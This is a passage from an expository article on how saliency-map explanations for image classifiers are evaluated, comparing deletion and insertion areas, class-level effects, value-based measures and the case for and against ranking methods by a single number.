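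If every photograph scores exactly its class mean, the standard deviations on the even mix are 0.20 for A and 0.05 for B. They show that A is less consistent, but not that its scores depend on the class or that another mix would put B ahead. A paired test doesn't reveal this dependence either. With 1,000 photographs, A could be significantly better on the even mix and B significantly better on the other, and both results would be correct for the kind of collection that the researchers sampled.

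When two methods run on the same images, changing the mix of classes can reverse their order only if each method wins on some class. When papers use different mixes, a method can score worse on every class and still get the higher average. Suppose method C scores 0.6 on huskies and 0.2 on wolves, which is worse than A on both. If one paper tests C on an even mix and another tests A on the mix with 20% huskies, C averages 0.40 and A averages 0.38.

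Per-class means solve both problems, because readers can reweight them to match the images they care about. They also show differences that an average hides, such as those Tomsett and colleagues found between frogs and other classes. In the wafer study by Jia and colleagues, Grad-CAM's deletion AUC was better on DenseNet121 than on ResNet18+CBAM for scratches (0.428 against 0.596) but worse for defect-free wafers (0.873 against 0.719). But with 1,000 test photographs spread over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each class would have only about one photograph, so means for broader groups, such as animals and vehicles, would be more practical.

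A large difference in scores between classes may come from the replacement value rather than the saliency maps. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) tested five saliency methods on time series, using two networks, four datasets and up to 300 series from each class. The study removed up to half of the points and measured ABPC, the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves.

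On FordA, a standard two-class dataset, integrated gradients had a mean score of 0.173 for one of the networks when zeros replaced the removed points. That mean combines an average of about 0.35 for one class with about 0 for the other. The replacements with the best overall scores often had the largest gaps between classes.

Baer and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to associate a replacement value with one of the classes. If the network associates a run of zeros with class 0, putting zeros into a series from class 0 will not lower its score, however good the map is. They report the pattern, but their experiment does not isolate this cause.

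They also propose subtracting a penalty from the mean. For two classes with mean scores m₀ and m₁, the adjusted score is

mean − α · ½|m₁ − m₀|,

with α between 0 and 1. For α = 1 and equally common classes, this is simply the score of the worse class. In the husky example on the even mix, A would get 0.30 and B would get 0.40, so the penalty reverses the order. The adjusted score discourages uneven performance, but it does not say which class did badly, and on an uneven mix it still depends on the class proportions. With many classes, the penalty averages over all pairs and may understate a failure on one of them. Printing the class means avoids these problems.

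Even the class means can't show which class has the better maps. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) used eight artificial datasets where the part of each series that separates the classes is known. The maps for class 1 matched those parts better in seven datasets, but class 0 scored better on the removal test in six. A gap between class means is therefore a reason to repeat the test with another replacement value before blaming the saliency method.

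A test set can also be usefully divided by attributes other than class label. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured the fidelity of explanations, meaning how closely they match the model, for models that use tables of personal data. Fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% lower than the overall average. For a classifier of medical scans, a similar check could compare hospitals, scanners or groups of patients.

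### The values in the map

In the breast study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had almost the same scores but produced visibly different maps for scans without a lesion. The area depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, so maps that look different can even have identical areas on every image.

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, altered a saliency map of a bird photograph. They multiplied the map's values by a constant and passed them through a softmax, which exaggerates the differences between values without changing their order. With larger constants, the highlighted area shrank from a broad patch to a small spot. Because the order stayed the same, all four versions had the same deletion and insertion scores. The standard deviation of these scores across images would also be the same.

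The loss matters to anyone who reads a map's brightness as the amount each input contributes. For the small model from earlier, f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄, with all inputs at 1, an exact map assigns 0.4 to x₄, 0.3 to x₂, 0.2 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₃. An exaggerated map assigns them 0.91, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. Both maps rank the inputs in the same order, so with a divisor of four both have an AOPC of 0.75, the best possible. But the exaggerated map attributes 91% of the score to x₄, which contributes 40%.

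Gomez and colleagues propose measures that use the saliency values. One of these, sparsity, is a map's maximum divided by its mean after the map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It distinguishes the exact map of f₁, which has a sparsity of 2, from the exaggerated one, which has a sparsity of 3.75. But the calculation doesn't use the model's output, so a high value shows that a map is concentrated but not that it is right.

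The file size that Samek and colleagues use in their review has the same limitation. They save each map as a JPEG and treat a smaller file as a sign that the map is easier for people to read, but a blank map would also produce a very small file. For VGG-16, the average sizes were 698 bytes for occlusion, 1,828 for LRP and 5,795 for integrated gradients.

Deletion correlation removes regions in MoRF order, records how much the model's score falls at each step, and correlates those falls with the map's values. For f₁ the falls are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The exact map has a correlation of 1 and the exaggerated map has 0.80. Insertion correlation does the same while restoring regions to a blurred image.

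Gomez and colleagues applied all five measures to a ResNet50 trained on bird photographs:

| Method | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Deletion correlation | Insertion correlation | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0161 | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.07 | 6.73 |
| Score-CAM | 0.0207 | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.05 | 5.96 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.0215 | 0.26 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 8.54 |
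| RISE | 0.0279 | 0.18 | 0.57 | −0.11 | 6.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0286 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.12 | 5.28 |

RISE comes fourth of the five on deletion AUC but has by far the highest deletion correlation. Deleting in the order it ranks lowered the score more slowly than for three of the other methods, but its saliency values tracked the size of each fall more closely. The insertion correlations are all close to zero. Gomez and colleagues interpret this as a sign that nobody has designed saliency methods so that their values track changes in the score, not as proof that the maps are poor.

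The correlations also have weaknesses. With deletion AUCs as low as 0.02, the score must reach almost zero within the first few removals, so most of the recorded falls are tiny whatever the map's values are. Each fall also depends on what the experimenter has already removed. Finally, adding a constant to every value in the map doesn't change the correlation. Adding 1 to the exact map of f₁ gives 1.4, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1, which still has a correlation of 1, although x₄ now seems only slightly more important than x₃.

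Ancona and colleagues had earlier proposed a measure, Sensitivity-n, that does not depend on the map's own removal order. A map satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, their values add up to the drop in the output when all n are removed. The exact map of f₁ satisfies it for every n. The exaggerated map fails for n = 2, since its values for x₄ and x₂ add up to 0.96 but removing both lowers the score by 0.7.

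No method they studied passes for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one value per feature cannot describe how features interact. They therefore drew 100 random sets of features of each size from each input and correlated the sums of the attributions with the drops in the model's output. Occlusion of single features is exact for n = 1 by construction, but its correlation fell as n grew in all their experiments. They recommend integrated gradients and similar methods for the joint effect of many features, and occlusion for finding the few most important ones. These recommendations match the crossing curves for the handwritten zero.

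On large photographs, 100 random sets are a tiny fraction of the possible sets, and small sets may barely change the output. Gevaert and colleagues therefore remove whole segments of the image instead of single pixels. Their version needs far fewer sets, but it tests only the total value of each segment, so two maps that distribute the same total differently within a segment get the same score.

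## Arguments for and against one number per method

An average area leaves out the shape of the curve, the mix of classes and the values in the map. Any summary leaves something out, so this alone is no reason to stop reporting the average. Whether one area per method is enough depends on what people use it to decide.

### The case for a single number

A developer choosing one saliency method for a product, or one of eleven settings of the same method, needs to rank the options. If two measures disagree, the developer still has to choose, and may weigh one against the other without telling anyone how. With a single number per method, others can see how the choice was made and repeat it.

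Choosing the number in advance also limits selective reporting. Suppose three methods are equally good, and a researcher who favours one of them tries 18 combinations of settings. If each method had a one-in-three chance of winning on each combination, and the results were independent, the favourite would win at least once with probability 1 − (2/3)¹⁸, or 99.9%. If the researcher had chosen one combination beforehand, the favourite's chance would be one in three. Results from different settings are correlated in practice, so 99.9% is too high, but searching would still help the favourite. Choosing two or three numbers beforehand would also limit this, because the protection comes from choosing before seeing the results.

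Averaging over many photographs also reduces noise, but it does not reduce an error they all share, such as the bias from a replacement value that suits one method.

Finally, the area has an exact definition, so a computer can search for saliency maps that improve it. Nobody can train a network to produce good explanations without first defining a numerical measure of how good an explanation is.

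### Training a network on the area

The October 2026 paper *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* introduces Ra-NEM, a method that optimizes the insertion area. This area is the average score over every size of the set of kept pixels, so the score at a randomly chosen size is an unbiased estimate of it. Ra-NEM can therefore raise the area by raising the score at random sizes, without running the classifier at every size.

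A second network, attached to the unchanged classifier, produces the map. For each training image, the program picks six sizes. For each size, it keeps that many top-ranked pixels and replaces the others with black, noise or a blur. It then adjusts the second network so that the classifier gives a higher probability to the class it originally predicted. A sharp cut-off between kept and replaced pixels provides no gradient to learn from, so the program uses a smooth version when it computes gradients. It also adds random noise to the map before sorting, so that lower-ranked pixels are sometimes kept.

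Training used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and took 12 to 16 minutes per classifier. The researchers then compared Ra-NEM with eight other methods on 1,000 different photographs. They scored each method by its insertion AUC with a blur minus its deletion AUC with black pixels.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
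| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM has the highest mean over the four classifiers, 0.494, but it ranks fifth on VGG16. A developer who used that mean to choose a method for VGG16 would pick Ra-NEM and get a score 0.137 lower than with RISE.

The lead on ResNet50 is also less certain than it appears in the table. Five more training runs with the same settings scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the published 0.607 but still above RISE's score.

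Ra-NEM's maps also did fairly well on measures outside its training objective. Ra-NEM needed to blacken 16.8% of the pixels to change ResNet50's prediction, compared with 24.2% for RISE. Its maps changed least on average when the researchers added slight noise to the image, although two other methods were steadier on ResNet50 and on ConvNeXt. Ra-NEM drew a map in about 0.004 seconds, while RISE took almost 13.

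Another check replaces the classifier's weights with random ones. The map should then change completely, so its correlation with the original should be near zero. Ra-NEM's mean correlation was 0.051, but that mean combines 0.182 for VGG16 with −0.096 for ConvNeXt, which partly cancel.

The researchers also tested Ra-NEM, RISE and integrated gradients on ConvNeXt, using the same replacement (noise, black or blur) for both areas. Ra-NEM came first with all three replacements, though its lead over RISE was 0.199 with black and 0.063 with blur. The researchers describe the ranking as stable. RISE beat integrated gradients with every replacement, but in the main test, which combines blur and black, integrated gradients scored 0.332 and RISE 0.253.

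Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (*Learn to Rank*, 2026) had already trained a network on both areas in April. With three extra optimisation steps per image, it scored 0.527 on a vision transformer, beating the best earlier method's 0.496.

### Opposite rankings from two reasonable definitions

The first argument against a single number is that faithfulness has several defensible definitions, and they can rank the same maps in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, break each definition into three components:

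- The comparisons: which altered inputs to compare with the original.
- The assessment: which change in the model score counts in the explanation's favour.
- The aggregation: how to combine the results into one number.

AOPC measures how much the model's score drops when an image's top-ranked regions are removed, and takes the mean of the drops. Insertion uses images that contain only the top-ranked regions, and a high score is better.

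Shanklin and colleagues call two definitions rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, there are two explanations that they rank in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Two maps pick different pairs as the most important:

| | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Top two features | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
| Score with only those two | 7 | 6 |
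| Score without those two | 5 | 1 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 13 | 14 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 15 | 19 |

The first map is better if the highlighted features should be enough by themselves, and the second is better if they should be necessary for the prediction. A third map assigns each feature the exact drop caused by removing it: 12, 3, 2 and 1. It is perfect under a definition that compares predicted drops with real ones, but it does worse than both other maps on sufficiency (19) and comprehensiveness (14).

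Each number is exact, so better measurement can't settle which one to use. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the intended use, because the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle it. A highlighted region can mean that the prediction depends on those pixels or that those pixels are enough to produce it, and the highlighting doesn't show which.

A defender of the single number can reply that one artificial example is enough to make two definitions rank-non-equivalent, so rank-non-equivalence doesn't show how often real rankings conflict. In the RISE experiment on ImageNet, all four methods ranked in the same order under deletion and insertion. The low agreement that Tomsett and colleagues found suggests that conflicts are common, but not that they are inevitable. The defender can also accept that the right definition depends on the use, and argue that one number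 per method may still be enough for each use.

Shanklin and colleagues' own case study shows that a use may settle only part of the definition. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a form of Shapley values that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. Applicants need to know where they fell short, which favours a reference close to the approval threshold. The bank's procedure allows this, although its published illustration uses a stronger profile.

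The purpose doesn't settle how to treat factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but add nothing unless both are present, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice that lists the two largest reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

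Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would show any effect.

The intended use of a saliency map may determine whether to test it by deletion or insertion, but not what should replace the removed pixels. In experiments on eight datasets, Gevaert and colleagues found that results from one dataset did not necessarily carry over to another, so they advise running a separate benchmark for each use.

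### Smooth maps and class-specific maps

A second argument against using one number per method is that explanation quality has parts that trade off against each other, and a single number cannot show how much weight each part gets. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* identifies two such parts, stability and sensitivity to the class.

The analysis puts the maps for all classes of one image side by side in a matrix, scaling each map so that its values add up to one. It then computes the matrix's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly the matrix can amplify what goes into it, in independent directions. A large σ₁ means that small changes in the outputs can change the map a lot, which shows up as noise. If every singular value except σ₁ is zero, all classes get the same map. The paper therefore defines

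stability = 1/σ₁ and sensitivity = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

LRP has a setting, γ, that gives extra weight to positive contributions. On an ImageNet photograph, γ = 0.005 gave a noisy map with high sensitivity. With γ = 0.3 the noise disappeared, but sensitivity was low, so the maps for different classes may be hard to tell apart. The researchers prefer 0.04, where both were high. They then checked which γ came out best under three measures, using 100 images from each dataset:

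| Measure | Best γ on ImageNet | Best γ on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Stability times sensitivity | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Deletion AUC over the first 5% of pixels | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Entropy (how widely the map spreads its values) | 0.3 | 0.10 |

A developer who tuned LRP on ImageNet by deletion AUC would choose 0.3, the value the paper uses to illustrate low sensitivity. That value may be acceptable for finding the object in a picture, but it is a poor choice for explaining why the classifier labeled the image "husky" and not "wolf".

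One argument for a single number is that a developer has to choose one γ anyway, and the paper multiplies the two parts into a single score. But multiplying also imposes a trade-off between the parts, since a 10% gain in one makes up for a loss of about 9% in the other.

The combined score also can't replace a removal test, because it doesn't depend on how the classifier responds to an altered image. Suppose a method marks a different arbitrary pixel for each of the ten digits. All ten singular values are then 1, and the combined score is √10 ≈ 3.16, the highest possible value, compared with 1.18 for the best real method on MNIST.

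### Choosing settings that make a method win

The third argument is a warning from Picard and colleagues that a researcher could dishonestly pick a replacement value to favour one method. The researcher could defend the choice by citing earlier papers, because several settings are common in the literature.

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, searched for the combination of evaluation settings that most favoured a chosen method over two others. They compared LRP, the gradient method and a version of SHAP on four datasets, with 100 to 1,000 images from each. For each dataset, they allowed three patch sizes, three replacements (two kinds of noise and a blur) and the option of normalising the maps, giving 18 combinations.

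On MNIST, changing only the replacement for perturbed pixels, from uniform noise to a blur, moved LRP from last place to first. With uniform noise, the areas were 20.23 for the gradient, 23.94 for SHAP and 25.19 for LRP, where lower is better. With a blur, they were 22.96 for the gradient, 24.87 for SHAP and 19.31 for LRP.

On a set of chest X-rays, the search could put any of the three methods first:

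| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the standard settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

The areas differ so much between rows partly because they seem to be totals over the steps rather than averages. This doesn't affect the order within a row.

The search had less success elsewhere. On ImageNet, the gradient method stayed first whichever method the search favoured, although its lead over SHAP shrank from 3.79 to 0.45. It also stayed first each time on a set of clothing images.

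As a defence, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every allowed combination of settings and averaging the ranks. Over the four datasets, LRP came first with 0.29, followed by SHAP with 0.31 and the gradient with 0.41. The gradient had won on three of the four datasets under the standard settings, so averaging the ranks changed the conclusion considerably.

The printed average ranks for the chest X-rays can't all be right, because with three methods they must add up to 1, and they add up to 0.91. LRP's narrow lead over SHAP is therefore unreliable.

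Wickstrøm and colleagues also note that the defence takes a lot of computation, and that somebody still has to choose the allowed combinations. A dishonest researcher could add settings that favour a particular method. The ranks also depend on which other methods are compared.

Fixing the settings before seeing any results is simpler and works with a single number. This prevents researchers from searching for favorable settings, but the chosen settings may still be poor. An experienced researcher may also know from earlier papers which replacement helps which method. Repeating the test with a few other settings, also fixed in advance, would show whether the result depends on the choice of settings.

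### When the score becomes the target

The fourth argument applies to methods like Ra-NEM that optimise the area. The area is only a proxy for faithfulness, so optimising it will favour any change that improves the area, even if the result is no more faithful. In Samek and colleagues' review, the dog that lost most of its score while still looking intact shows how the two can differ.

Schinagl and colleagues warn that a network trained to rank single pixels could learn fine patterns that exploit weaknesses of one classifier. During training they therefore rank the squares of a grid, vary the grid's size from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28, shift it at random and penalise isolated peaks in the map. They still call the two areas proxy measures.

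Ra-NEM's training ranks single pixels. The Ra-NEM paper relies instead on random sizes and three replacement values, including the two used in the main test, black and blur. The paper also defends the area as a target, arguing that the best possible curve keeps the prediction as accurate as possible for every number of pixels.

A single ranking can give the best set of pixels at every size only if each best set contains the best smaller sets. The researchers accept that this is unrealistic for many models. For example, an ear alone might give "husky" a score of 0.4, while the eyes or the nose alone give 0.1. Eyes and nose together give 0.9, the ear with either of them gives 0.5, and all three give 1.0. The ear is the best single region, but the best pair is the eyes and nose. Inserting the ear first gives an average score of 0.63, and inserting it last gives 0.67. Training on the area would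 therefore put the ear last, and a person who looked only at the top region would miss the strongest single piece of evidence.

Evidence is mixed on whether optimised maps fail on other measures. Schinagl and colleagues tested MDA, an earlier method that optimises the insertion and deletion areas separately for each image. On one vision transformer, MDA had the second-best difference between insertion and deletion of the eight earlier methods. But when they multiplied each photograph by its map, which darkens the parts with low values, the model's score fell by 49% on average, more than for any other method except Grad-CAM. With maps from their own network, which was trained on the same two areas, the score fell by only 16%.

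Optimising the areas therefore doesn't have to ruin this other measure. A useless map that is 1 everywhere also does well on it, because it leaves the photograph unchanged and causes no drop. Ra-NEM's good results for stability are more reassuring, but a stable map can still be wrong. A more direct check would use networks whose important pixels are known, such as those Zhang and colleagues built.

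### Reporting several measures

Researchers usually address the limits of a single number by reporting several measures. They then need a rule for choosing between methods, and a popular one is to average each method's ranks across the measures. This again produces one number per method, with weights that depend on which measures the researchers happened to include.

In the comparison by Schinagl and colleagues, which method is better depends on the measure. They report eight quality measures for their network with the extra optimisation steps and for TIS, a method that withholds groups of patches from a transformer. Their network does better on six. Four of those are areas for deletion and insertion, or for closely related tests that track accuracy, and the other two are differences between those areas. TIS does better on the remaining two, both of which come from multiplying the image by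 the map.

| How to count the measures | Average rank: trained network | Average rank: TIS |
|---|---|---|
| All eight separately | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| The six area measures as one, the other two separately | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Each group as one | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Each way of counting is defensible, but one gives a win, another a loss and the third a draw. Average ranks, like win rates, ignore the size of the differences.

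Keeping the measures apart avoids hidden weights but may leave no winner. On VGG16, RISE had the best area and Ra-NEM the steadiest maps:

| Method | Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | Change under slight noise (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.532 | 0.354 |
| IBA | 0.522 | 0.305 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.395 | 0.179 |

IBA finds important regions by adding noise that limits the information the classifier receives. None of these three methods beats another on both measures. Each of the other six methods did worse than RISE on both, so a developer who cares only about these two measures can discard those six without deciding how to weight the measures. The choice among the remaining three then depends on how much area the developer would give up for steadier maps.

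### What the reporting checklist asks for

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, July 2026) proposed a ten-item checklist for papers that use saliency methods and similar explanations. Three items cover the question: the model and the output being explained, what counts as a feature, and the reference input. Four cover the method: how it represents a missing feature, how it samples or follows a path, which mathematical properties it satisfies, and how large its approximation errors are. The last three cover the evidence: a check with random weights or labels, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

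Requiring both faithfulness and stability partly addresses the second argument. The checklist does less to address the first, because a paper can meet it with any of several measures of faithfulness and without explaining why the chosen one suits the use. Elsewhere in their paper, Sarpong and Commey recommend using several diverse measures and reporting disagreements between them, but the checklist doesn't require this.

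The checklist also does little to prevent researchers from searching for favourable settings. It includes items for the saliency method's reference input and sampling settings, but none explicitly for the removal test's replacement values, step size or stopping point. Nor does it include an item for whether the researchers fixed these beforehand. One worked example gives only an insertion AUC of 0.74 for an image classifier. Without the replacement value, the score for random ordering or the number of images, a reader can't tell whether that is good. The other example, for a credit model, gives a measure of faithfulness but none of stability, so it doesn't meet the checklist's own requirement.

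Sarpong and Commey's list has no item on whether a method was trained on the measure its authors report. They offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard, so such an item would be easy to add.

### Where one number is enough

One number per method is enough when the only goal is to rank methods for a single classifier and a fixed purpose, using a test that matches that purpose. For example, a team that wants to find the few regions that most affect one classifier's score can choose between methods by deletion AUC over the first few per cent of the image, with the settings fixed beforehand. One number can also signal a fault. If a software update moves a method's area to the level of random ordering, something has probably broken, and the team can start looking for the cause without a second measure.

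One number per method isn't enough to support a general claim that one method is more faithful than another, because the order of the methods may change with the definition, the settings, the classifier or the dataset. It also isn't enough for a tool whose users ask why the model preferred one class to another, since a good area doesn't guarantee that the maps differ between classes. A doctor who has to trust the map of one scan can't rely on a mean over other scans, however precise. If a method was trained on the area, the area mainly shows that the training worked, so a buyer should ask for a result on a test that the training didn't use.
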